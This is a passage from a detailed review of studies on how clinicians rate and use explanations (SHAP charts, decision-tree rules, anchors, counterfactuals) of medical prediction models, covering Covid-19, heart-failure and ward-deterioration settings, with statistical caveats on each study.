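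Each clinician saw three displays for every patient. One was a SHAP chart of the model's prediction. Another was a Bayesian network, the type of model that Kyrimi and colleagues used for trauma patients. The network is a separate model with its own prediction, so it does not explain the tree-based model at all. The rules came from AraucanaXAI, a post-hoc method that fits a new decision tree around each patient. For the invented heart-failure patient, it would work like this:

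1. The program gathers patients from the training data who resemble this one and creates artificial patients similar to them.
2. It runs the model on all of these patients to find out which ones the model labels high risk.
3. It grows one decision tree that reproduces those labels as closely as possible.
4. It follows the tree with the patient's own results. The first question might be whether NT-proBNP is above a cut-off. The answer is yes, and the next question is whether creatinine is above a cut-off. The answer is again yes, and the path ends at "high risk".

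Joining the answers gives the rule "if NT-proBNP is high and creatinine is high, the risk is high". An anchor for the same patient could have the same wording, but the tree's other branches also show what it predicts for a similar patient with normal creatinine. An anchor has no other branches, but its precision has been tested. A path through the tree has no tested precision, and its prediction can even differ from the model's for the patient it is supposed to explain.

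The tree contradicted the prediction next to it for two of the 50 patients in Pavia. Bergomi and colleagues report this as 96% fidelity, compared with 100% for SHAP. The 96% is a share of patients, so it is not comparable with an anchor's precision. Two clinicians assessed each patient, so four of the 100 assessments included a contradictory tree.

### Emergency doctors and the flowchart

The clinicians first watched a training video about the model and the three displays. Each then assessed ten patients and rated two statements about each display from 1 to 6: that it was intuitively understandable, and that it helped them make a proper decision. Bergomi and colleagues call these understandability and actionability. For each patient, the clinicians also chose the display that suited them best and said whether they agreed with the prediction.

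SHAP had the highest ratings for both qualities, AraucanaXAI the second highest and the Bayesian network the lowest. Infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP as the best display in 72% of their assessments. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. Clinicians with at least ten years of experience were almost evenly split, with 48% for SHAP and 44% for the tree.

In her master's thesis on the same ten clinicians, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, Orłowska hypothesised that emergency doctors would prefer quick, easily understood explanations and infectious-disease doctors more detailed ones. Instead, the infectious-disease doctors preferred SHAP, the simplest display, and the emergency doctors liked both SHAP and the tree. One emergency doctor, who talked through the task aloud, said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors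 carry in their heads, which is a likely reason they liked it. If so, familiarity with the format matters more than how much detail it contains.

The difference between the specialties is fragile. The emergency doctors' percentages correspond to 22 choices for SHAP and 18 for the tree. Each doctor made ten choices, so one doctor with different preferences could have reversed the order. The two specialties also did not differ significantly in how understandable or helpful they found SHAP or the tree, only in how they rated the network.

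Clinicians who understood a display usually also said that it helped them decide. The correlation between the two ratings was above 0.45 overall. Emergency doctors were the most open to the tree, but the correlation for their ratings of it was only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

Individual taste also played a large part. Bergomi and colleagues paired each emergency doctor with an infectious-disease doctor of similar experience and gave both the same ten patients. They measured how closely each pair's ratings agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. No pair reached 0.4 for any display.

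The researchers also timed two of the clinicians, one from each specialty, as they thought aloud. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on a tree. Talking slows people down, and comments on different displays sometimes overlapped, so the ratio between the two times is more informative than the times themselves.

### Agreeing with the model when it was wrong

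The model was wrong about five of each clinician's ten patients, and the clinicians knew that some of the predictions were wrong. They still agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias. Agreement rose with years of experience. The three clinicians who said they knew something about AI agreed least, with 70% to 80% of predictions, while the two who had expressed scepticism about it agreed with 90%.

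The figure probably overstates over-reliance. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic, which may not have been the only reasonable decision. The two recorded sessions suggest that many of the misclassified patients were borderline. The clinicians also didn't write down their own decision before they saw the model's, so we can't tell how often the model changed their minds. Finally, every clinician saw the five correct predictions first. Bergomi and colleagues chose this order so that early mistakes would not turn clinicians against the explanations, but it may have made them too trusting instead.

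The clinicians gave one answer per patient after seeing all three displays, so the study cannot show whether SHAP or the tree made them more likely to accept a bad prediction. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that clinicians could rely too much on SHAP because it is simple, and that the extra effort of reading a tree might make them think more critically. This is plausible, but they have no data on it. The two clinicians they timed spent longer on the trees, and both still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

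### Five measurements without names

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. The clinicians' specialties ranged from general practice and surgery to psychology, and they had between two and 30 years of experience. Each received an information sheet with three explanations of a prediction about one intensive-care patient: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a model made of short weighted rules. The patient was invented, with arbitrary values for five measurements called X1 to X5. Röber and colleagues left out medical names so that expert knowledge would not affect the answers.

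The rules are the model here, as in the dementia study. Each rule that fits the patient adds its weight to either death or survival, and the model predicts the outcome with the larger total. The patient on the sheet has X1 = 4, X2 = 9, X3 = 2, X4 = 2 and X5 = 7.

| Rule's conditions | Fits the patient? | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 below 8 and X2 above 2 | Yes | Survival | 1.0 |
| X1 above 3 and X3 below 3 | Yes | Survival | 0.3 |
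| X3 above 1 and X5 above 6 | Yes | Death | 0.7 |
| X1 below 3 and X5 above 3 | No | Survival | 0.3 |

The prediction is survival, because the weights for it total 1.3 and those against it total 0.7. To work this out, a reader has to check eight conditions, drop the rule that does not apply and add up the weights on each side. With 40 rules, few people would manage this at a bedside.

The three explanations on the sheet do not describe the same model. In the SHAP chart, X5 lowers the patient's risk of death more than any other measurement, but the only rule that uses X5 and fits the patient counts towards death. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would change to death if X1 fell to 2 and X3 rose to 5, but the rule model would still predict survival, again by 1.3 to 0.7. The interviewees could therefore compare how the three forms look and read, but not how well each one explains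 a prediction.

Removing the medical names also had a drawback. Clinicians in earlier studies judged an explanation largely by whether its reasons matched their own, and no one can make that comparison when a feature is labelled only "X5".

### Too simple to believe

The interviewees clearly tended to prefer the feature-importance scores, which they found intuitive and could take in at a glance. Two of the ten who discussed the question said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased towards it. Interviewees found that counterfactuals took longer to read but showed the effect of a change. One clinician objected that a counterfactual draws attention to a different patient, and asked why it should be this one out of endless possible patients.

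Clinicians liked the scores for their simplicity, but it also made some of them suspicious. One called such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable", and another asked, "is it really then that simple?" The first clinician said that knowing how the rules reach a decision made a prediction more believable. Interviewees also said that rules resemble medical reasoning, in which a doctor rules out breast cancer in a two-year-old without further thought. They felt that rules gave them a sense of control and something concrete to base a high-stakes decision on.

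Röber and colleagues argue that a very simple explanation carries two opposite risks. A clinician who already agrees with the prediction may accept the explanation too readily, since nothing in it raises a doubt. An experienced clinician may dismiss it altogether, reasoning that nobody would need AI if the answer were so easy. The researchers did not test this argument.

The suspicion is partly justified, because a SHAP chart leaves out thresholds and interactions. The rules on the information sheet were believable because they were the whole model, which has little to do with their if-then form. An anchor or a path through an AraucanaXAI tree simplifies a complex model as much as a SHAP chart does, and a clinician who understood this would have the same reason to doubt it. The Pavia clinicians, who were shown real patients and named measurements, rated the simplest display as the most helpful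 for their decisions.

Some interviewees' trust depended mainly on things other than the form of the explanation. Three of the eight who were asked about trust said that it comes automatically once a device has been tested and approved, just as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. About half of the eleven interviewees brought up the model's background unprompted, such as the data behind it and how its developers had validated it. The Dutch paediatricians' high ratings for past performance also suggest that trust depends on more than the form of the explanation. One interviewee distinguished trust from responsibility and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable answering for a decision they had not reached themselves.

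### Scores for quick decisions and rules for audits

Röber and colleagues conclude that the explanation should suit the situation. They propose feature-importance scores for quick decisions, and rules or counterfactuals for detailed analysis and audits. This fits their interviews, in which the scores were the quickest to read and two of the ten interviewees thought a large number of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot, though useful for research. But the interviewees were giving opinions about a toy example, and none of them had to make a quick decision or audit a model.

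The timings from Pavia support the proposal's point about quick decisions, but the doctors' preferences fit it less well. Emergency doctors usually have to decide faster than infectious-disease doctors, so the proposal implies that they should lean more towards the scores, yet they chose the tree more often than the infectious-disease doctors did. Longer rules also take longer to read. The students tested by Ribeiro and colleagues were faster with one short anchor than with LIME's weights. A single rule with two conditions may be quick enough for a ward round even if a tree or a set of weighted rules is too slow.

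The best support for using rules in audits comes from Gennatas and colleagues, who traced some disputed rules back to faults in the intensive-care records. Those rules were the model itself, whereas an auditor who used AraucanaXAI on the Covid-19 model would read rules from a separate tree for each patient, and a few of those rules might contradict the model.

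## Heart-failure specialists compare SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, published in June 2026, Haas, Högemann and Thomas report interviews with 15 German professionals who treat heart failure. They showed each participant a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and a real anchor, all explaining the same prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the anchor last. But eleven spoke well of the anchor's usefulness, while ten did so for SHAP.

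### One patient and seven blood values

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* is part of KardioInterakt, a German research project on monitoring heart-failure patients at home. In the planned system, a skin patch measures seven blood values and sends them through a phone app to a model. The model predicts the risk of decompensation, a worsening in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood and fluid builds up in the body. By default, the system alerts the cardiologist when the risk is above 67%. The cardiologist decides whether to call the patient, change the medication or arrange hospital care.

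The patch was still at an early stage, so the researchers trained a random forest on routine laboratory results from 118 patients at a German university hospital. After cleaning, they had 173 observations, 95 of them from patients with decompensation. The inputs were NT-proBNP, creatinine, haemoglobin, lactate, potassium, sodium and pH. The model classified 90% of the test observations correctly, but the test set contained only about 15% of the patients, fewer than 20 people. Haas, Högemann and Thomas say the model is not fit for clinical use.

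In a companion paper, *Symptoms and causes of obstacles in AI-based telemonitoring*, Haas, Hammer and colleagues (2026) judge the hospital's records inadequate for training and validating a model. The records did not show exactly when a patient had decompensated, so a model could not reliably learn which blood results come before decompensation. The project switched to artificial data for its later models. These data problems would invalidate a study of how well the model predicts, but they matter less for a comparison of displays. An explanation could still look odd because of a fault in the model.

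The three displays appeared in a prototype of the doctors' web portal. SHAP was a chart with coloured bars. The counterfactuals were a table of numbers showing how the risk would change in three scenarios where some blood values were different. The anchor was three lines of text giving conditions on two blood values and a risk band of 67–100%. Two cardiologists who had not helped develop the system, each with more than 40 years of experience, had checked the patient's case and the displays for plausibility.

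The participants were twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist who specialised in blood disorders and cancer. They had between one and 43 years of experience, and eight had never used AI at work. All routinely interpreted the seven blood values. The researchers interviewed them for 27 to 43 minutes, briefly explaining how to read each display and asking open questions about it based on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale questionnaire. They varied the order of the displays between participants and asked each participant to rank the displays at the end.

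### A clear winner and a close contest for second place

The paper gives the mean ranks, how often SHAP ranked first, and how often the anchor ranked first and last. The rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.20 |
| Anchor | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2.53 |

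SHAP's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the participants had ranked the displays at random, one of the three would have received twelve or more first places in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The order of the other two is much less certain. The figures suggest that ten or eleven people preferred the counterfactuals to the anchor. If everyone had chosen between those two at random, a split at least that uneven would occur 30% of the time if the number was ten, and 12% of the time if it was eleven.

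The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, which may have attracted people interested in digital health. Such people might view all three displays more favourably, but there is no obvious reason they would favour SHAP in particular.

The researchers also classified the interview remarks as positive or negative. The next table shows how many people made at least one remark of each kind. Some took no clear position, so the two numbers do not always add up to 15.

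| Topic | SHAP: positive / negative | Counterfactuals: positive / negative | Anchor: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the prediction | 14 / 1 | 12 / 2 | 10 / 4 |
| Level of detail | 10 / 5 | 11 / 4 | 10 / 5 |
| Completeness | 10 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| Actionability | 12 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| Usefulness | 10 / 4 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 2 |
| Accuracy | 9 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 4 / 8 |
| Trust | 11 / 4 | 12 / 3 | 7 / 6 |

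(The paper's text says that eleven respondents were negative about the anchor's completeness, but its table shows eleven remarks from ten people.)

The anchor did badly on completeness and accuracy, and people were split on whether they trusted it. It did about as well as SHAP on usefulness and on actionability (whether people could see how to use the prediction in patient care). The counterfactuals did about as well as SHAP on trust. Differences of one or two people mean little, so SHAP was not clearly ahead on every topic, even though it ranked first.

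The accuracy question was how much people could learn from the explanation about the prediction's reliability. They could learn very little from any of the three displays, because all three describe the model, which may be wrong. Medically sensible reasons are some indirect evidence that a prediction is reliable, but the eight people who doubted the anchor on this point were probably closer to the truth than the nine who were positive about SHAP.

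The trust question was whether the explanation helped people recognise when to trust the model and when to be wary. The participants saw one prediction and did not have to recognise a wrong one during the interview, so their answers are opinions about whether they could. The same caution applies to the Dutch paediatricians' ratings of a very similar statement.

### Why specialists wanted more than a correct rule

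Ten of the 15 complained that the anchor was too simple or added little to what they knew. "I already knew that," the internist said. "I don't need the AI to restate it." No one made this complaint about the other two displays. Eleven people were positive about the anchor's usefulness, so at least six of them must also have made this complaint. Judging by the quotations, several people who saw little in the rule for themselves could imagine it helping someone else or serving as a quick first cue, which may explain the overlap.

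An anchor can meet the usual precision threshold and still draw this complaint. The method favours rules that apply to many cases, and these tend to be short. If a model relies mainly on signs that every cardiologist watches, its anchors will be short lists of those signs.

Clinicians in earlier studies trusted explanations that matched their own reasoning. This rule apparently matched it, but only four people said the anchor agreed with their clinical reasoning, while ten said so of the SHAP chart. One cardiologist was pleased to see NT-proBNP at the top of the chart because he or she would have guessed it. The difference is probably because readers who found NT-proBNP where they expected it could then see how the model had treated other values, whereas the anchor gave them nothing more to check.

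Four clinicians also found the risk band of 67–100% too wide, and one of them said it did not help in deciding which patient to attend to first. The band was this wide because the anchor explained the whole category that triggers an alert, so a patient with a risk of 68% and another with a risk of 99% could get the same three lines. The developers could use narrower bands, but more of the altered cases would then fall outside the band, so the rules would need more conditions and would apply to fewer patients. The wide band might also suit some users, as Haas, Hammer and colleagues found that some physicians in the project wanted the risk as a percentage while others preferred categories.

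The anchor also left out five of the seven blood values, so readers could not tell whether any of them had counted against the warning. One cardiologist objected that the rule reduced the patient to two laboratory values and wanted to know how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Another said experienced cardiologists prefer to see the broader set of data.

The neurologists in the dementia study had the opposite objection, that the rules contained conditions they did not expect. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Someone who is going to follow a rule needs it to be medically sound and sees surprises as a warning sign, while someone who already has a prediction and wants to know the reasons for it hopes to learn something. A rule that explains a prediction to an expert therefore has to include something unexpected without seeming wrong, which is hard to do with only two conditions.

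The complaint may not apply to anchors in general, because everyone judged the same one. The patient was in the alert band, and a prediction closer to the cut-off can need a much longer rule. A cardiologist might find such a rule more informative, or might reject it as the neurologists did. The explanations also differed in format (a chart, a table and a text) and in how much information they contained. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text", so the bar chart may explain part of SHAP's lead.

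Some of the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues had found feature-importance scores, the simplest display on their information sheet, suspiciously simple. In the German study, the anchor was the simplest explanation. Clinicians seem to become suspicious of whichever explanation looks simplest, whether it is a list or a rule. But the Dutch clinicians still tended to prefer the simplest display, unlike the Germans.

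### A short rule for somebody else

Participants suggested several uses for the anchor. One cardiologist thought it would help in an unfamiliar field by showing which measurements the model used. Another suggested putting it in a discharge letter or sending it to a general practitioner. A third liked having cut-offs to "keep at hand" as a signal to look more carefully, and a fourth called two measurements a pragmatic start. Six people praised the quick overview the rule gave, and four praised how little time it took to read.

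These are specialists' guesses about what other people need. The researchers deliberately recruited people who routinely interpret the seven values, so they interviewed none of the general practitioners or other non-specialists the rule was supposed to suit. The participant whose training was furthest from cardiology was the internist, who already knew the information in the rule.

Evidence from laypeople is also mixed. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, one participant thought that a short rule for identifying birds could list something a person might miss in the picture. Another called the rule "just too broad" because it could apply to many other birds.

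A general practitioner would also be less likely than a cardiologist to notice what the rule omits. The cut-offs are a particular risk because they are not clinical limits, and a patient just below one may still be at high risk. A doctor who reuses them for other patients is treating a description of a model trained on 173 observations as a guideline. In the planned system, the prediction would change as new blood results arrived, but a rule printed in a discharge letter would stay the same.

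Two nurses are too few to show whether nurses want something different from doctors. A larger survey about deterioration alerts on hospital wards provides more evidence on this.

### Three scenarios that looked like three dates

Every participant had received a short introduction to each display, but many still needed help. Seven were unsure about parts of the SHAP chart, such as its axis labels or units, and one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation from the interviewer cleared this up, and most people then found the chart intuitive. Four people wondered where the anchor's cut-offs had come from.

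The misreading of the counterfactuals was more serious. Six participants took the three scenarios for measurements of the same patient at different times. A doctor who reads them that way could mistake hypothetical changes that lower the risk for real improvement, and might decide that the alert no longer needs a response. The mistake is easy to make because doctors usually see laboratory results in tables of values over time. Participants also asked for data over time. One wanted to see how steeply a value had risen, and another said that a risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how much it had changed.

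Some readers also took the counterfactuals as advice on treatment. One cardiologist said they showed which therapies to pursue, because the risk fell when a value changed. Another warned that the haemoglobin scenario might lead someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong step. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 is incompatible with life, although two very experienced colleagues had checked the displays beforehand.

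Haas, Högemann and Thomas recommend limiting counterfactuals to clinically meaningful changes. This would remove impossible values, but a feasible change can still mislead. One participant noticed that raising haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk more than lowering NT-proBNP did. The difference may reflect the particular changes in the table or chance in a small data set. Either way, it does not show that raising a patient's haemoglobin would prevent decompensation.

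One cardiologist drew similar conclusions from the SHAP chart, saying that they would take it into account when choosing medication doses and would look into problems such as anaemia. Looking into anaemia is a sensible response to low haemoglobin, but a SHAP score does not indicate what dose to give. The chart also did not mark normal ranges, and one nurse said they would consider it complete if it did.

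The researchers conclude that clinicians need short, practical guidance on reading explanations more than technical training, partly because only a few people asked in detail what SHAP values mean. This is weak evidence, because people may not ask about something they think they understand. In the tests with students, confidence in an explanation was a poor predictor of whether people could use it correctly, and nobody tested these 15 clinicians on what the bars meant. An interviewer was also there to correct mistakes, but clinicians would not have that help when an alert arrives in the middle of a clinic.

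### The chart first, with more detail on request

Eight of the 15 participants wanted to combine explanations, either all three or at least SHAP with counterfactuals. One suggested showing the SHAP chart automatically and letting doctors click through to the counterfactuals. Another thought SHAP might be enough for routine follow-ups but that counterfactuals would be better for complex decisions.

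Haas, Högemann and Thomas propose a layered display based on these suggestions. The SHAP chart appears by default, the counterfactuals are one click away for questionable or high-stakes predictions, and the anchor is available where simple cut-offs would help. Some laypeople in *EUCA* had asked for similar layering within a single rule, with only its top levels shown at first and the details on request. The proposal addresses the complaint of seven participants who thought the counterfactuals took too long to read, and it keeps the anchor available for the two people who liked it best.

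However, nobody has used the layered display. The participants saw the three explanations one at a time and then imagined having them together. The researchers acknowledge that showing several explanations could overload clinicians, slow them down or reduce their trust if the explanations contradict one another. They suggest an experiment comparing one explanation, several and none.

The design also depends on doctors knowing when to click to see the counterfactuals. They would do so when a prediction seemed doubtful, but wrong predictions don't always seem doubtful. For example, the model might give a patient a high risk because of a raised NT-proBNP when that patient's level is always that high. The chart would put NT-proBNP at the top, as a cardiologist would expect, so the cardiologist would have no obvious reason to look further. Doctors could trust a chart because it looks familiar,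 as they trusted X-ray highlighting for being in the right place, and stop checking too early.

All 15 participants agreed that explanations made the tool more valuable, but none had tried it without explanations, and one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype. Five participants said they would come to trust such a system only slowly, by using it, and that explanations could help build trust but not replace that experience.

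SHAP may also be a poor default in other clinics. Duke, Sandøe and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-selective explainability*, studied a clinical decision-support system whose SHAP explanation was of no use to the clinicians who met the patients.

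## Nurses and physicians rate explanations of a deterioration alert

Only two of the 15 heart-failure professionals were nurses, although nurses are often the first to notice that a patient on a ward is getting worse. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a preprint published in July 2026, Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 clinicians, more than half of them nurses, about explanations for a model that warns of such deterioration. The feature-importance explanation scored highest for stated trust, ahead of the counterfactual and the anchor. The differences were small, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

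### Five patients at high risk

The clinicians worked in critical care and hospital medicine at two American academic centres, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Chicago. Twenty-one were nurses, 11 were physicians in training, six were senior physicians and one gave no role. The survey took 48 minutes on average, and 23 of the 62 people who started it did not finish. Those who dropped out may have included clinicians with little patience for explanations.

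The model is a neural network that reads 55 kinds of patient data, including vital signs and blood results, in time order. It predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Brown and colleagues trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions in Chicago.

The researchers based the test cases on five real patients, picked at random from the 5% with the highest predicted risk. They altered a small share of the readings to raise that risk further. A physician on the team checked that the five synthetic patients looked realistic and seriously ill.

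For each patient, clinicians learned that the model had predicted a high risk. They read a table of 13 measurements and ranked the five they thought best showed the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated three statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement): that the explanation increased their trust in the prediction, that it increased their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation. A closing questionnaire asked about each type of explanation in general.

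### Explaining measurements that change over time

The heart-failure model used one value for each blood test. This model uses a series of readings, so its explanations have to identify both a measurement and a time.

The feature-importance scores came from a method for neural networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call Integrated Gradients. The program starts with a baseline patient and changes all the measurements together, in small steps, until they match the real patient's. At each step, it calculates the gradient for each measurement, which is how fast the prediction would rise if only that measurement increased. The score of measurement *i* is its average gradient multiplied by its total change:

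$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the patient, *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the predicted risk, and α is how far the program has moved between the baseline and the patient, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients scores, like SHAP scores, add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's, but the two methods can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If one input goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every step, while Shapley's formula attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

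Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 training patients as the baseline and rescaled the scores to show clinicians how many standard deviations each one lay above or below the average score for that patient. In their example, the oxygen concentration staff were giving the patient 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5. The rescaled scores no longer add up to the predicted risk, so a clinician can't tell from the 4.5 how much of the risk the oxygen accounts for.

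The counterfactuals came from CoMTE, which Ates, Aksar and colleagues developed to diagnose problems in supercomputers and described in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020). The program finds a real case in the training data that the model classifies differently. It then replaces curves in the case being explained with curves from the training case, one whole curve at a time. In the simplest version, it swaps in the curve that changes the prediction most at each step and stops when the prediction has changed enough.

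For the ward patients, the predicted risk had to fall below the top 5%. In one example, this required a lower heart rate, a slower breathing rate, less added oxygen and a higher blood pressure. Every borrowed curve came from a real patient, so this method is less likely to produce impossible values like the sodium level that a cardiologist objected to in the heart-failure study. The combination can still be implausible, because it mixes two people's measurements.

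Each condition in an anchor for this model has a time attached. In one anchor, for a patient in the top 5% of risk, the conditions were lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, delivered oxygen above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. Air is about 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition means only that the patient was receiving some extra oxygen.

The times in such a rule make it hard to reuse, because the next patient may have had a lactate test at a different hour or not at all. The rule also doesn't show whether the heart rate was rising or falling. The other two explanations were charts that included the patient's curves, so clinicians could see the trend. Several of the German heart-failure specialists had wanted to see trends.

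### A small lead for feature importance

The table shows the average ratings. Clinicians gave the first rating in each pair after every patient and the second in the closing questionnaire.

| Statement | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
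| I understood the explanation | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.82 |

Brown and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the order of the explanations, the patient, and clinician characteristics such as role, hospital and initial trust in models. After adjustment, the trust ratings clinicians gave after each patient were 0.21 points higher for feature importance than for the anchor (P = .001) and 0.17 points higher than for the counterfactual (P = .007). If one clinician in five moved up one step, for example from neutral to "I agree somewhat", the average would rise by about 0.21. Clinicians' answers varied much more than that, with standard deviations of 0.82 to 1.03.

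In the closing questionnaire, the adjusted gap between feature importance and the anchor was 0.24, which was not statistically significant (P = .059). The gap hadn't shrunk, but the estimate was less certain because each clinician gave one answer per explanation instead of five.

The closing result may still be the more realistic of the two. The analysis accounted for some clinicians being more trusting overall but, as described, it did not account for some consistently preferring charts and others preferring rules. If clinicians have such preferences, one person's five answers are not independent evidence about charts and rules, and the P value of .001 would be too low.

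Clinicians mildly agreed with a statement that the anchor had increased their trust, and their average rating was significantly above zero in both questionnaires. However, they did not rate any predictions without an explanation, so there is no baseline for their answers. Kyrimi and colleagues did compare predictions with and without explanations, in a study of trauma clinicians, and found that the explanations made no difference to trust.

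Understanding followed the same pattern. After each patient, clinicians rated their understanding of the model an adjusted 0.18 points higher with feature importance than with the anchor, and their understanding of the explanation 0.22 points higher. Neither difference was significant in the closing questionnaire, where the scores for being understood were almost equal, at 0.85 for feature importance and 0.82 for the anchor. The patient mattered about as much as the type of explanation. Clinicians rated their understanding of the model 0.20 points lower for the third patient than for the first, and their understanding of the explanations 0.24 points lower.

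These ratings show how well clinicians felt they understood. None of them had to predict what the model would do with another patient. Students' ratings were a poor guide to how well they did on that task.

### What clinicians changed in their own rankings

The rankings are a better test of influence than the ratings, because Brown and colleagues could compare the five measurements a clinician chose before and after each explanation. To rate an explanation's influence, a clinician has to guess what they would have thought without it.

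People are often wrong about how much an explanation affects them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two treatments for patients with sepsis. Some cases came with a model's suggested doses, and some also had a simple feature-importance explanation. The suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained suggestions.

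People can also put more trust in the less useful explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked members of the public to judge the fat content of meals with a computer's help. Participants preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the computer had recognised, but they were better at spotting its mistakes when it showed photographs of similar meals instead.

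In the deterioration survey, clinicians changed the rank of 0.81 measurements on average after seeing feature importance, 0.68 after the anchor and 0.54 after the counterfactual. The overall average was 0.68, and any revision counts as at least one change, so clinicians kept their ranking after at least about a third of the explanations. The true share is probably much higher, because swapping two measurements counts as two changes.

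Clinicians revised their rankings of important measurements after each of the three types of explanation, but their self-reports differed somewhat. In the closing questionnaire, they rated how much each type had influenced their choice of measurements: 0.59 for feature importance, 0.23 for the anchor and 0.21 for the counterfactual. Only the rating for feature importance was significantly above zero.

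Feature importance's lead over the anchor is less certain here than it appears from the averages. The unadjusted difference was 0.13 changes, and it rose to 0.24 (P = .030) only after adjustment. Order had a strong effect, with clinicians making fewer changes after later explanations.

The task also suited feature importance. Clinicians had to rank five measurements, and the chart showed the five with the largest scores, which was almost the answer. An anchor doesn't rank its conditions, so even a clinician who accepted the rule would not know which condition to rank first.

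The chart also had more content. It showed five to seven measurements, because Brown and colleagues added any that the counterfactual or the anchor had used, while the counterfactuals showed three to five and the anchors had two to six conditions. A clinician who saw the anchor first could still find new measurements in the chart, but one who saw the chart first could find none in the other two displays. This could have raised the number of changes after the chart, and perhaps its ratings.

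The table of patient data may have had the opposite effect on all three explanations. It listed only the 13 of the model's 55 measurements that appeared in at least one of the study's explanations. Clinicians had therefore already chosen from a list that left out most of the measurements that mattered less to the model's predictions, so the explanations had less to add.

The survey could not show whether the changed rankings were better, because nobody had established which five measurements were the right answer for these patients. Clinicians also made no treatment decisions. The survey shows only that they sometimes took the explanations into account, though Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations can improve decisions by offering a second opinion.

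### Short rules and combined displays

Fewer than half of the clinicians (18 of 39) wanted to see several types of explanation together, and these clinicians had never used a combined display. Seven of the 18 wanted all three types. The totals imply that five wanted feature importance with counterfactuals, three wanted feature importance with rules, and three wanted counterfactuals with rules. Brown and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that clinicians generally prefer several types together, and they recommend that developers offer several.

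Most clinicians wanted less detail. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the few most important measurements, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule. The heart-failure specialists, however, complained that a short rule was superficial. This difference partly reflects the length of the rules. The specialists were judging a rule with two conditions, while some rules in the deterioration survey had six, each with its own time.

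However, shortening an anchor by dropping a condition can lower its precision. A clinician who asks for the few most important conditions is asking for something close to a feature-importance list with cut-offs.

Clinicians' written comments separated the three types more clearly than their ratings did.

| Type of explanation | Positive | Negative | Both | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
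| Counterfactual | 4 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Anchor | 5 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

At most 25 people commented on any one type of explanation, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to comment. Anchors ranked low, as in the German interviews, but here counterfactuals did no better. Format may explain part of the result in both studies, since the anchor was the only explanation in plain text in each.

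### Nurses and physicians

Brown and colleagues found that role did not significantly affect how much trust the explanations added. But nurses and physicians differed in how important they considered explanations. Before seeing the cases, nurses rated the importance of explanations 1.0 on average, and physicians rated it 1.50. Afterwards, the nurses' average was still 1.0, but the physicians' had risen to 1.89 (P = .017).

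Judging by the averages, the researchers counted 18 physicians, including the person who gave no role. The physicians' combined score rose from 27 to 34 out of a possible 36. The increase was consistent but small in absolute terms, and it left almost no room for a further rise.

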